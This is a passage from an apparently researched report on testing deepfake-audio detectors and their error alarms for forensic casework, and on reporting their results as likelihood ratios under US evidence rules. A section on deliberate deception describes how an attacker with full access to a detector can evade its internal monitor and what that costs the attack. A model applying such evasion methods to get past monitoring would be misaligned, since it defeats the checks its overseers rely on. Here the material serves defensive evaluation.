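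Sometimes no threshold is worth using. Niekurzak and colleagues calculated costs for a setting in which 5% of recordings are fake and a false alarm costs ten times as much as a missed fake. Compared with never raising an alarm, their detector at its best threshold cut the cost by only 10% on the familiar collection and by practically nothing on the newer one.

A stricter threshold can also make the reviewers' work harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found that when a face recognition system was at its strictest setting, people caught less than half as many of its false matches as at lower settings, probably because the faces in the remaining false matches looked more alike. The false alarms that remain at a strict audio threshold may likewise be the ones that most resemble attacks. A laboratory should therefore measure how often its reviewers reach the right answer,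 and record a miss whenever they wrongly dismiss an attack.

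## Testing the alarm before relying on it

A threshold set on one collection of recordings may not suit another, so a laboratory should test its alarm before an examiner uses it in a case. The laboratory should set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate before testing, because a poor result is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Test | What the laboratory does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
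| New recordings | Runs the detector and the alarm on labelled recordings that resemble casework and come from outside the training data | The detector does no better than giving every file the same label, or the alarm misses its limits |
| New model version | Repeats the measurements after every update or change of detector | The alarm misses its limits, even if the detector has become more accurate |
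| Harmless damage | Compresses, re-records or otherwise degrades clips with known labels | The alarm fires too often when the verdict is still right, or stays quiet when the damage has made it wrong |
| Deliberate deception | Asks a specialist to attack the detector, first ignoring the alarm and then trying to avoid it | Nearly as many attacks get past the detector and alarm together as got past the detector alone |

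### New recordings

The detector can fail the first test before anyone looks at the alarm. Nguyen and colleagues trained their five audio language models on ASVspoof 2019 and also tested them on three other collections. The table shows each model's accuracy when it wrote reasons and, in the last column, when it gave only a verdict.

| Model | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | Fake or Real | In-the-Wild | In-the-Wild, verdict only |
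|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.0% | 93.8% | 60.3% | 40.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.2% | 92.7% | 54.3% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 96.4% | 93.5% | 60.2% | 38.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 95.6% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 55.4% | 84.5% |
| Granite 3.3 | 96.1% | 94.6% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |

In-the-Wild, the collection of celebrity recordings, contains 11,816 fakes among 31,779 clips, according to Zhou and Wang. That is 37.2%, the same as Qwen2-Audio's accuracy, so the model probably labelled all or nearly all of the clips fake. Labelling every clip genuine would have been 62.8% accurate, better than any of the five models when they wrote reasons.

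An alarm is of little use on such a detector. If it fires on 80% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones, then in 1,000 clips with 628 wrong verdicts, it flags 502 of the wrong ones and 37 of the right ones. The reviewer has to open more than half the files, and 27% of the unflagged verdicts are still wrong. If every verdict is "fake", the wrong verdicts are the ones on genuine speech, so an alarm that could find them well should replace the detector.

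Gemma was the only model that beat the constant answer on In-the-Wild, and only when it gave no reasons. When it was asked for reasons, its accuracy fell by 29 points. A laboratory would have to accept that loss to get an alarm based on conflict between the model's reasons and its verdict.

Other detectors do much better on the same recordings. In *DetectZoo*, a detector built on a larger version of XLS-R had an equal error rate of 1.2% on In-the-Wild. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports about 98.7% accuracy for each of two proprietary systems. A laboratory whose detector fails this test should therefore look for a better detector before working on the alarm.

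#### Larger collections of field recordings

A good score on In-the-Wild may not carry over to other field recordings. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. Labelling every clip genuine would have been right 74.1% of the time, while the best of the 11 detectors they compared, an audio language model called ALLM4ADD, was right 69.0% of the time. Unfamiliar languages can't fully explain the poor results, because ALLM4ADD's equal error rate was 45.8% even on the English clips. Some labels also depend on judgement, since the team accepted certain clips as fake when the speaker said something clearly out of character.

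Detectors also perform poorly on newer voices in clean recordings. In Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, AASIST was right 48.17% of the time. It labeled 47.4% of genuine clips and 51.1% of fakes "real", so that label is almost useless for telling whether a recording is genuine. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* notes that no results for Podonos' telephone-quality clips were public after the October 2026 release, so a laboratory that handles phone calls will have to run its own test.

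Video detectors show a similar drop. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that detectors with near-perfect scores on FaceForensics++ (99.6%) did far worse on its collection of more than 50,000 clips, including deepfakes that had circulated online.

These evaluations tested detectors, not alarms, so they show where an alarm is likely to be useless but not where it works. The laboratory also needs separate results for different groups of recordings. *DeepFense*, a framework for comparing audio detectors, found severe biases by audio quality, speaker gender and language in detectors that performed well overall.

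### Finding what failed

When a detector does badly on new recordings, the cause may be cheap or expensive to fix. The audit of AASIST and SSL-AASIST found the cause in three steps, using ASVspoof 5 as the new material:

1. Train a probe on the last layer before the output. If it separates genuine speech from fake, the information has survived and the fault comes later.
2. Keep the detector's scores and move the threshold. If most errors disappear, the scores still rank the clips well and the threshold was in the wrong place.
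3. Keep everything up to the last layer and refit the final step. If this removes many more errors, the information was there but the old weights used it badly.

Errors that remain after the third step suggest that information was lost earlier in the network, and only retraining could restore it. The auditors chose each new threshold and set of weights using one part of the labelled recordings and measured the errors on another.

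| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer (AUROC) | 0.859 | 0.996 |
| Errors before any repair | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Errors after moving the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Errors after refitting the final step | 23.0% | 3.0% |

Moving the threshold removed 85% of SSL-AASIST's errors but only 23% of AASIST's. SSL-AASIST therefore mainly needed a new threshold, while AASIST probably needs retraining, though the audit did not test this.

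The choice of layer for the probe matters. AASIST's frequency branch held more information than its last layer, and a probe there suggested that a low-effort repair could remove 48% of the errors. Refitting the final step removed only 39%, because that step receives only the last layer's output.

Because SSL-AASIST's speech network had an advantage on ASVspoof 5, its result needs checking on other recordings. Zhou and Wang's In-the-Wild results agree with the audit's diagnosis. On In-the-Wild, the best threshold would remove 72% of the average error, although the ranking was worse than on ASVspoof 5.

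Li and colleagues tested the same design on two collections and found a different fault in each. On In-the-Wild, its scores had an AUROC of 0.973 but its verdicts were right only 56.0% of the time, which again suggests a misplaced threshold. On their own collection, the AUROC was 0.514, so the scores barely separated real clips from fake ones and no threshold could help. Training the design on SpoofCeleb, another collection of fakes, instead of ASVspoof 2019 lowered its equal error rate on their collection from 49.4% to 27.7%. A laboratory therefore has to check for both faults with each new kind of recording.

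Repairing the detector makes errors rarer, so a smaller share of alarms will point to real errors. The alarm may also catch the remaining errors less often than it caught the old ones, so the laboratory has to measure the alarm's hit rate again.

### A new model version

The audit applied the same nine questions to AASIST and SSL-AASIST to test whether a finding about one detector holds for a closely related one.

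| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is confidence lower on wrong verdicts? | Yes, on familiar data | Yes, on familiar data | Held |
| Does evidence of a fake survive inside the network after an attack? | Yes, but it fades on new data | Yes, but it fades on new data | Held |
| Can a single direction in the activations change the verdict? | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Can an attack easily make genuine speech look fake? | Yes | Only on new data | Held conditionally |
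| Which branch drives the verdict? | Time and frequency about equally | Mostly time | Reversed |
| Which features does the final step rely on? | Mostly averages and the master node | Mostly maxima | Reversed |
| Why does the detector fail on new data? | Lost information | Misplaced threshold | Reversed |
| Can an attacker avoid the monitor without losing control of the verdict? | The question can be tested | The best monitor reads the same place that controls the verdict | Could not be asked |
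| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | No single band carries much | The features do not correspond to frequencies | Could not be asked |

The reversal in the final step is the easiest to verify, because it needs no probe. The 160 numbers that each detector computes before its verdict form five blocks of 32. Two blocks hold the maximum and the average over the time branch, two hold the same for the frequency branch, and the fifth comes from a "master node" that gathers information from both. The final step is a weighted sum, so the gap it produces between genuine and fake speech splits exactly into five parts:

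Contribution of a block = sum of (weight × difference between the averages for genuine and fake speech)

The total gap in AASIST was 20.46, with 5.92 (29%) from the master node and 0.36 (2%) from the time maxima. In SSL-AASIST, the total was 18.60, with 1.27 (7%) from the master node and 6.42 (35%) from the time maxima. Maxima from both branches together supplied 8% of the gap in AASIST and 62% in SSL-AASIST. An auditor who had studied only AASIST could reasonably have ignored the time maxima, even though they were a main source of evidence in SSL-AASIST.

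Monitors transfer just as badly between models, layers and data sources. With thresholds set on clean audio, AASIST's best distance monitor flagged 73% of harmlessly processed clips, while SSL-AASIST's best flagged 2.5%. But a monitor on any of the 24 transformer layers in SSL-AASIST's speech network flagged all the processed clips. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained to spot altered recordings also failed when the models' training analyses came from a different source.

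#### Why three out of nine is not a rate

The audit shows that findings can fail to carry over between similar detectors, but not how often, because it compared only one pair. Its nine questions were not randomly chosen, and several concern the same parts of the network. Even if they had been independent and random, three successes out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 65%. The audit also repeated its main AASIST experiments three times but ran several SSL-AASIST ones only once.

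The similarities between the two detectors should have made them more likely to agree. But *DeepFense* found that the first stage, where they differ, affects performance most, while the later layers, whose design they share, hardly matter.

Detectors can disagree even when they share a first stage. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* examined three detectors that all start from the same speech network, WavLM, and perform about equally well. They relied on different cues: stretches without speech, faults in particular speech sounds, and the overall quality of the spectrum. An update can therefore change what a detector's alarm responds to without changing the detector's accuracy.

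### Harmless damage

The third test is most informative when the laboratory runs the same clips before and after the damage. Suppose the detector correctly accepts 500 genuine phone recordings but wrongly rejects 50 of them after a messaging app compresses them. A useful alarm fires on most of those 50 and few of the other 450. If it fires on 40 of the 50 and 360 of the 450, it fires on 80% of each group, so it is detecting compression, not errors.

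The laboratory needs to test each kind of damage separately. With a threshold set on clean audio, a monitor on AASIST's first filters flagged 3.0% of clips with added random noise but 90.3% of MP3 files, so it would have passed a test that used only noise.

Recordings often suffer several kinds of damage in a row. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for 102,726 clips in several languages, with trimmed silences, echo, background music, compression and brief dropouts. SSL-AASIST had an equal error rate of 42.6%, while the best competing team reached 5.10%. The equal error rate is calculated at a threshold fitted to the test data, so SSL-AASIST's high rate came from ranking the clips poorly rather than from a badly chosen threshold. The test also used new languages and voice generators, so the damage may not be the only cause of the errors.

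Results on lighter damage were only a rough guide to results on heavier damage. One team placed tenth in the English development round, with an equal error rate of 16.03%, and third in the harder final round, with 8.04%. Luong and colleagues also note that severe processing can give genuine speech some features of fake speech, and that real platforms may process sound in more complex ways than their simulation. This is another reason to test with the apps and phones found in casework.

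### Deliberate deception

An attacker who knows about the alarm can try to avoid triggering it while also fooling the detector. In the audit's test of such an attacker on AASIST, the monitor's AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that attacked clips usually looked less suspicious than harmless ones. But the attacks' success rate against the detector also fell, from 92.2% to 13.0%.

The audit's author proposes this loss, the evasion cost, as a second measure of a monitor's worth:

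Evasion cost = 1 − (success rate while avoiding the monitor ÷ success rate while ignoring it)

By this measure, a monitor that catches nobody can still be useful because avoiding it ruins most attacks. But an attacker can choose to ignore it. With a false alarm rate of 5%, AASIST's best monitor missed about 39% of attacks. If that rate applies here, an attacker who ignores the monitor gets about 36% of attempts past both the detector and the monitor (0.92 × 0.39), while one who avoids it gets at most 13% past. A sensible attacker would ignore the monitor, so 36% is the better estimate of the remaining risk. This figure is rough because it combines results from separate experiments, but it shows why a laboratory should report the success rate of the attacker's best option along with the drop in success from avoiding the monitor.

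How much an attacker loses by evading the monitor also depends on the attacker's skill. A better method might evade it with a smaller loss. But the audit's attacker had full access to the detector's internals, which a forger using a commercial tool normally lacks. The audit had no comparable result for SSL-AASIST, where the best place to monitor is also the place that controls the verdict.

Weak attacks can make a detector look safer than it is. SSL-AASIST resisted a quick attack much better than AASIST did, but a more persistent one succeeded on roughly 82% to 100% of clips. The specialist should also try to make genuine speech look fake. SSL-AASIST resisted this fairly well on familiar recordings, but the attack succeeded almost every time against both detectors on the new collection. In the dismissal case, someone could use such an attack to discredit a genuine admission.

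### Controls, separate recordings and a log

Every test needs a matched control, which is a harmless change of the same size as the one under study. Without it, the laboratory can't tell whether the alarm reacted to an attack or would react to any change. Measurements inside the network need controls too. In the audit's activation swaps, random numbers produced most of the apparent effect.

The laboratory should set the threshold on one group of recordings and measure its performance on another. All clips from the same speaker or session should go in the same group, or the test will be too easy. *When Stillness Looks Fake* divided its video recordings this way and aimed for 5% false alarms. Across its combinations of detector and collection, the median rate on the second half was 5.1%, and the rates ranged from 3.7% to 6.3%. The gap between speaking and silent people remained, so even a properly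 tested threshold can be unfair to some recordings.

The second group must also contain enough wrong verdicts. If a detector makes 30 errors on 1,000 recordings and the alarm catches 24 of them, the measured hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. SSL-AASIST made only seven errors on its familiar test recordings, too few to measure an alarm well.

Finally, the laboratory should keep a log that staff can add to but not delete from. The log from the audit includes several conclusions that were later reversed, including the original expectation that activations would reveal errors better than confidence would.

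Each log entry should identify the model version, recordings, control and threshold used to produce a result. If an alarm fails and the laboratory adjusts it until it passes on the same recordings, the log will show that the laboratory used those recordings to choose the adjustment. The laboratory then needs new recordings for the final test.

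## Acting on an alarm and reporting it to a court

Suppose the detector labels the dismissal recording "real" at 97% and a well-tested alarm fires. The examiner has to decide what to do with the file, and later what to write in a report for the judge and both sides' lawyers.

### What to do when the alarm fires

The examiner should withhold the verdict, because a client who hears "real" may act on it before anyone can correct it. Reversing the verdict would also be premature, since an alarm doesn't show that the recording is fake. The result is inconclusive until someone has looked further.

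Boato and colleagues want forensic software to work this way by default. In a December 2025 position paper, they argue for a design but do not test it. Three of the five authors also work at Truebees, a forensics company with an interest in where the field goes. The group argues that a fake now often goes through several edits that leave overlapping and sometimes conflicting traces, and that a vote among detectors reduces those traces to one number nobody can interpret. They propose an "AI forensic agent" that chooses tools to suit the file, weighs how reliable each one is, and abstains when the evidence is weak or contradictory.

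A system can decide when to abstain using methods such as conformal prediction, which limits the error rate among the cases the system answers. That guarantee depends on new files resembling those used to set the rule for abstaining, and a disputed phone message may not resemble them.

Abstaining can also do harm, which the paper hardly discusses. The employee needs the recording to prove the case, so an "inconclusive" result helps the company even if the recording is genuine. A laboratory that abstains on most phone messages could report a very low error rate and still be of little use to honest people. It should publish its abstention rate alongside its error rate.

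The proposed agent would also use a language model to explain its findings, through written reasoning and perhaps a debate between several agents. Boato and colleagues accept that such models are not yet reliable enough for forensic work. Another reason for caution is that the written reasons audio language models give are only weakly linked to the evidence. But a laboratory can adopt the rule of abstaining and escalating without building the agent.

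#### Finding an independent method

A second method is useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Rerunning the same detector or asking it to reconsider doesn't meet that condition, and a different detector trained on the same fakes may not either. Having a person listen to the recording does, but people are poor at detecting fakes by ear.

The recording's origin is usually a better place to look. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a commentary on US rulemaking, describes a list that the law professor Daniel Capra proposed for the federal committee on evidence rules. It gives eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication:

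- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts
- a copy offered without the native file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa points out that at most two of these describe anything a person could see or hear in the item. In the dismissal case, the examiner could ask for the employee's phone, the original file and the messaging app's records, and check whether the manager was in the building at the time. A forgery that fools the detector does not affect any of this evidence.

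Some generators also mark what they produce. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, looked for these marks in images that people had posted on X as the work of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Every check for C2PA metadata, which documents a file's origin and edits under an open standard, came back negative because X strips out metadata. But OpenAI's checking tool found the company's watermark in 36 of 200 AI images and in none of 200 real photographs.

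A watermark is therefore strong evidence that an image is fake, but on these figures an image without one is only about 1.2 times as likely to be real as fake, before any other evidence. This is partly because the first marked images appeared on 25 April 2026, four days after the generator's launch. But even among the 55 AI images posted from that date on, the tool found a mark in only 36. Voice generators may differ, and a forger can choose one that adds no mark.

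### How much a second detector adds

Ali also tested the effect of requiring two detectors to agree before a laboratory calls an image fake. The idea comes partly from Scots law, where a crucial fact in a criminal case generally needs evidence from two independent sources. The test used three open detectors, 2,000 AI images and 2,000 real photographs. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the published counts.

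| Rule for calling an image fake | AI images caught | Real images called fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single detector | 79.1% | 5.5% | 14 |
| At least one of the three | 95.7% | 20.7% | 4.6 |
| At least two of the three | 69.5% | 1.7% | 42 |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% | probably above 36 |

Requiring two detectors to agree made a "fake" finding about three times as strong as one from the best single detector, but it missed three in ten AI images. Requiring all three to agree caught almost none, mainly because one detector had a badly placed threshold and on its own flagged only 7.5% of AI images. Unanimity produced no false positives in 2,000 photographs, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.18%, so a unanimous finding may be no stronger than one from two detectors.

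The comparison with Scots law depends on the detectors being independent. If the three detectors had made their mistakes independently, two or more of them would have wrongly flagged about 19 of the real photographs. Two or more flagged 33, so their errors overlapped more than independent errors would have.

The gain is uncertain for two other reasons. Ali notes that a single detector with a stricter threshold also produces fewer false positives but misses more fakes, and leaves that comparison to future work. The real photographs dated from 2004 to 2014, while the AI images were new, so differences in age and format may have helped the detectors.

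The absence of an alarm can't serve as the second source, because the alarm reads the same network that produced the verdict, and whatever misled the network may also have kept the alarm from going off. Failing to find corroboration doesn't prove that an image is authentic either. In this test, 98% of the real photographs were flagged by fewer than two detectors, but so were 31% of the AI images, so this result is only 3.2 times as likely for a real photograph as for an AI image.

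### Why examiners report ratios

A verdict of "real" mixes the examiner's job with the court's. The study *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* separates them with a standard rule from decision theory. It is rational to treat a recording as fake when

Likelihood ratio for "fake" > (cost of rejecting a genuine recording ÷ cost of accepting a fake) × (prior chance of genuine ÷ prior chance of fake)

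The left side describes the evidence, and an examiner can estimate it from tests. The right side depends on the rest of the case and on how bad each mistake would be, which are questions for the court. When a detector prints "real", its developer's choice of threshold has already settled both sides, and the developer may have chosen that threshold for screening phone calls at a bank.

A ratio also means the same thing whichever tool produced it, and a value of 1 favours neither side. The study cites guidance from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes that expresses ratios in words and reserves "extremely strong" support for those above a million. By that standard, most results from deepfake detectors are modest.

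#### An illustrative example

In this example, which uses invented counts, a laboratory tests its detector on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake clips that resemble the dismissal recording, and notes which clips set off the alarm.

| Result | Genuine clips | Fake clips | Ratio in favour of "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "real" | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Labelled "real", alarm fires | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Labelled "real", alarm quiet | 800 | 40 | 20 |

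This is a fairly good alarm. It fires on 56% of the fakes that the detector passes as real and on 11% of the genuine clips it accepts, so it is five times as likely to fire when a "real" verdict is wrong as when it is right. A "real" verdict alone favours "genuine" by 10 to 1. The alarm reduces that by a factor of 5, so the two together still favour "genuine" by 2 to 1. They would favour forgery only if the alarm's own ratio were above 10.

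What the ratio means for the case depends on the other evidence:

| Chance of genuine from other evidence | After "real", alarm ignored | After "real", alarm fires | After "real", alarm quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 95% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | 99% |

Without the alarm, the examiner might have written that the detector classified the recording as genuine with 97% confidence. With it, the report could read:

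> The detector labelled the recording "real" and its alarm fired. In our tests on comparable recordings, this combination occurred in 100 of 1,000 genuine clips and 50 of 1,000 fakes. It is therefore about twice as probable if the recording is genuine as if it is fake (95% interval 1.4 to 2.8), which is weak support for the recording being genuine. We also examined the phone and the original file, and describe those findings separately.

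The 97% no longer appears because it was an uncalibrated score that a reader would probably mistake for the chance that the recording is genuine.

#### Reporting a quiet alarm

In the example, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20 when the alarm does not sound, so the absence of an alarm is informative. It would still be a mistake to write that the detector found the recording genuine and that the absence of an alarm confirmed it. A reader would count two findings, although the laboratory made one measurement and the figure of 20 already accounts for the absence of an alarm.

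The gain also disappears if the forger uses a method that does not trigger the alarm. Suppose the 90 fakes that pass as real include many with altered wording, and the alarm fires on only 5 of them. The ratio with a quiet alarm is then 800 to 85, or 9.4, slightly lower than with no alarm at all. The report should therefore name the kinds of fakes used to calculate the ratio. If the laboratory has never tested the alarm on comparable recordings, it should report the ratio for the verdict alone and state that it gave no weight to the alarm's silence.

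For a "real" verdict, the laboratory needs to know how often the alarm fires on fakes and on genuine clips that were labelled "real". It can't get these counts from published studies. The word test by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, had no genuine clips.

#### Where the calibration recordings come from

The work on calibrated speech scores shows how easily a likelihood ratio can be wrong. The team built five small detectors, each trained to find one flaw in synthetic speech: jumps in pitch, an over-smoothed spectrum, damaged phase (the relative timing of the sound's component waves), odd changes in energy, or stray tones. They converted each detector's score to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and added the results. Adding them is valid if the flaws occur independently of one another, both among genuine recordings and among fakes.

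They judged the result with Cllr, an error measure that rises when a ratio points the wrong way, and rises more when the misleading ratio is larger. A system that always reported a ratio of 1 would give the court no information and would score 1. The team tried four sources of fakes for the calibration and tested each on ASVspoof 2019. Only a pooled set of fakes from ASVspoof 2019 itself brought Cllr below 1, to 0.638 at best. Artificially damaged speech, fakes from the 2015 collection, and ASVspoof 2019 fakes that the team matched to each small detector separately did not bring it below 1.

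With the pooled set, 50 clips of each kind of fake were enough for the best result, and adding more made little difference. The choice of recordings therefore mattered far more than their number. Even the best version had an equal error rate of 19.76%, so the method is a demonstration and not a casework tool. On a newer collection of recordings made outside the studio, some genuine speech also produced ratios that indicated a flaw.

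A laboratory therefore shouldn't use a ratio measured on studio speech in a report about a compressed phone message. It also shouldn't multiply separate ratios for the verdict and the alarm, because both come from the same network and are unlikely to be independent. The illustrative table avoids that problem by counting each combination of verdict and alarm directly.

### Keeping a record that another expert can repeat

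The company will probably hire its own expert, who should be able to rerun the analysis and get the same numbers. Boato and colleagues call for a "digital chain of custody" that lists the models and versions used, their settings, the order in which they ran, and the analyst or system component that ran them. They also want results to remain open to revision when better tools appear. For a case with an alarm, the record should include:

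- the file as received, a checksum that would reveal any later change, and every converted copy
- the detector's raw scores, its threshold and, if it writes reasons, the complete text
- the alarm's score and threshold, and what it reads
- the counts behind each ratio and a description of the test recordings
- every run, including any that the examiner decided not to use
- what each reviewer already knew when they examined the file

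*From Scores to Evidence* (September 2026) is an example that readers can check, and it lists a code repository. For 4,080 clips from ASVspoof 5, it records the parts of each decision alongside the final score. These include an ordinary detector's score, a vote by the ten most similar recordings in a labelled reference set, a measure of whether the clip is closer to genuine or fake examples, and the result of a watermark test on a specially marked copy. The record also shows when a part is unavailable.

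Two of its clips, both fakes, show what the extra fields reveal. The detector scored the first 1.00, meaning certainly genuine, but none of the similar recordings supported that. The final score was 0.28, and the system correctly called the clip fake. The detector scored the second 0.07, which pointed to a fake, but the similar recordings all supported "genuine", and the system got it wrong. Tracing that mistake to the reference recordings requires the full record, not just the final scores. It also requires knowing the true label, because the conflict looked equally sharp in both clips.

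The record made the system easier to inspect, but its equal error rate on these clips was 8.43%, compared with 6.71% for the best plain detector. Disagreement between the fields was also a poor alarm. The fifth of the clips with the largest gap between scores contained 18.5% of an earlier version's errors, while a random fifth would have contained 20%. Picking the clips closest to the decision threshold instead found 61.5%. The team set the thresholds on the same clips they used for evaluation, so results on new recordings could be worse.

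The team also warns that speaker identifiers, details of the similar recordings and watermark keys may be too sensitive to publish. A laboratory that keeps such a record needs a way to show it to the opposing expert without making it public.

#### Whether reviewers decide better with an alarm

*From Scores to Evidence* tested no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see the extra fields. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because reviewers of face matches did worse at the system's strictest setting, and frequent false alarms may make examiners less attentive.

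A laboratory can measure this with its own staff by mixing files with known labels into the normal queue, showing the confidence and alarm for a random half of them, and comparing how often examiners accept fakes and reject genuine recordings in each half. The share of false alarms in the test should match the share in real work, because a test in which most alarms are justified would make the examiners look more attentive than they are.

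Until it has those results, the laboratory should report the ratio for the software and the examiner's opinion as separate findings. Ideally, the examiner who applies the second method should not know the detector's result or whether the alarm fired. Otherwise, the laboratory could present two opinions as independent when one influenced the other.

### Rules of evidence at the end of 2026

In US federal courts, the dismissal recording would raise two separate questions. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, distinguishes openly acknowledged AI output, which may be unreliable, from deepfakes, which may not be what they appear to be. The court would therefore need to consider whether the detector's verdict, which is AI output, is reliable, and whether the recording, which may be a deepfake, is authentic. State courts have their own rules.

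#### The detector's output

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule covers examiners who use AI to reach a conclusion. If an examiner does not report that the alarm fired, the opposing party can argue that the testimony fails the last requirement, because the alarm concerns whether the method worked on this particular file.

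Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, for example if the employee's lawyer uploads the recording to a website and offers the court a printout. To close that gap, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, which would have applied the same four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Some people thought it was too early for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. In the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one commenter objected that readers would have to work out how standards written for human experts apply to algorithms.

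The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note would have judges consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
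- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works

A laboratory that tests its alarm on recordings like the disputed one and keeps a full record could answer most of these questions. Under the note, a court should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but the party offering the output can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. This gives measured performance more weight than a fluent explanation from the model, which fits what is known about such explanations.

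Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before going further, and a September report from the U.S. Courts (2026) still lists the rule as under consideration. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project. For now, examiners have to prepare for the Rule 702 test.

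#### The recording itself

To get the recording admitted, the employee needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who was in the room is usually enough. The committee's working draft of a Rule 901(c) would change this when the other side alleges a deepfake. The company would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the recording. If it did, the employee would have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. A witness's word would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a good fake can deceive a witness too.

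An alarm could matter at both stages, though less than the company might hope. In the example, a "real" verdict with the alarm still favours "genuine" by 2 to 1, so the company couldn't honestly present it as evidence of fabrication. It would need other evidence, such as a missing original file. If the company got past that stage, the alarm would weaken the employee's reply. With a ratio of 2, the recording is more likely than not to be authentic only if the other evidence already puts the chance above one third. If the alarm had not gone off, the ratio would be 20, and a chance above about 5% would be enough. Judges don't have to reason in these numbers, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the rest of the case.

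The committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents reported a deepfake challenge (also reported by IBTimes UK). Brinsa adds that the response rate was 45% and that a survey of challenges can't count fakes that nobody questioned. In a Texas case that illustrates the problem, an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a federal indictment, which the government later dropped. The docket contains no ruling on authenticity, nothing public suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication, and nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

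Courts have more clearly rejected general doubts about evidence. Furman cites a 2019 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the case. In a 2021 case in New York, a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence lawyers claimed without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Neither decision concerned a detector's score, but they suggest that the company would not succeed by showing only that detectors are sometimes fooled. A fired alarm at least concerns the disputed file, provided that the company can show how often it fires on genuine recordings of the same kind.

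Other courts may act sooner. Wilbur (2026) reported in early November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected that month.

Sending a flagged recording to a second analyst can create a legal problem in US criminal cases. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a forensic expert violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what another analyst had reported. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it, and most appear to think the expert may not. A laboratory that uses a second analyst should therefore expect that analyst to testify in person.
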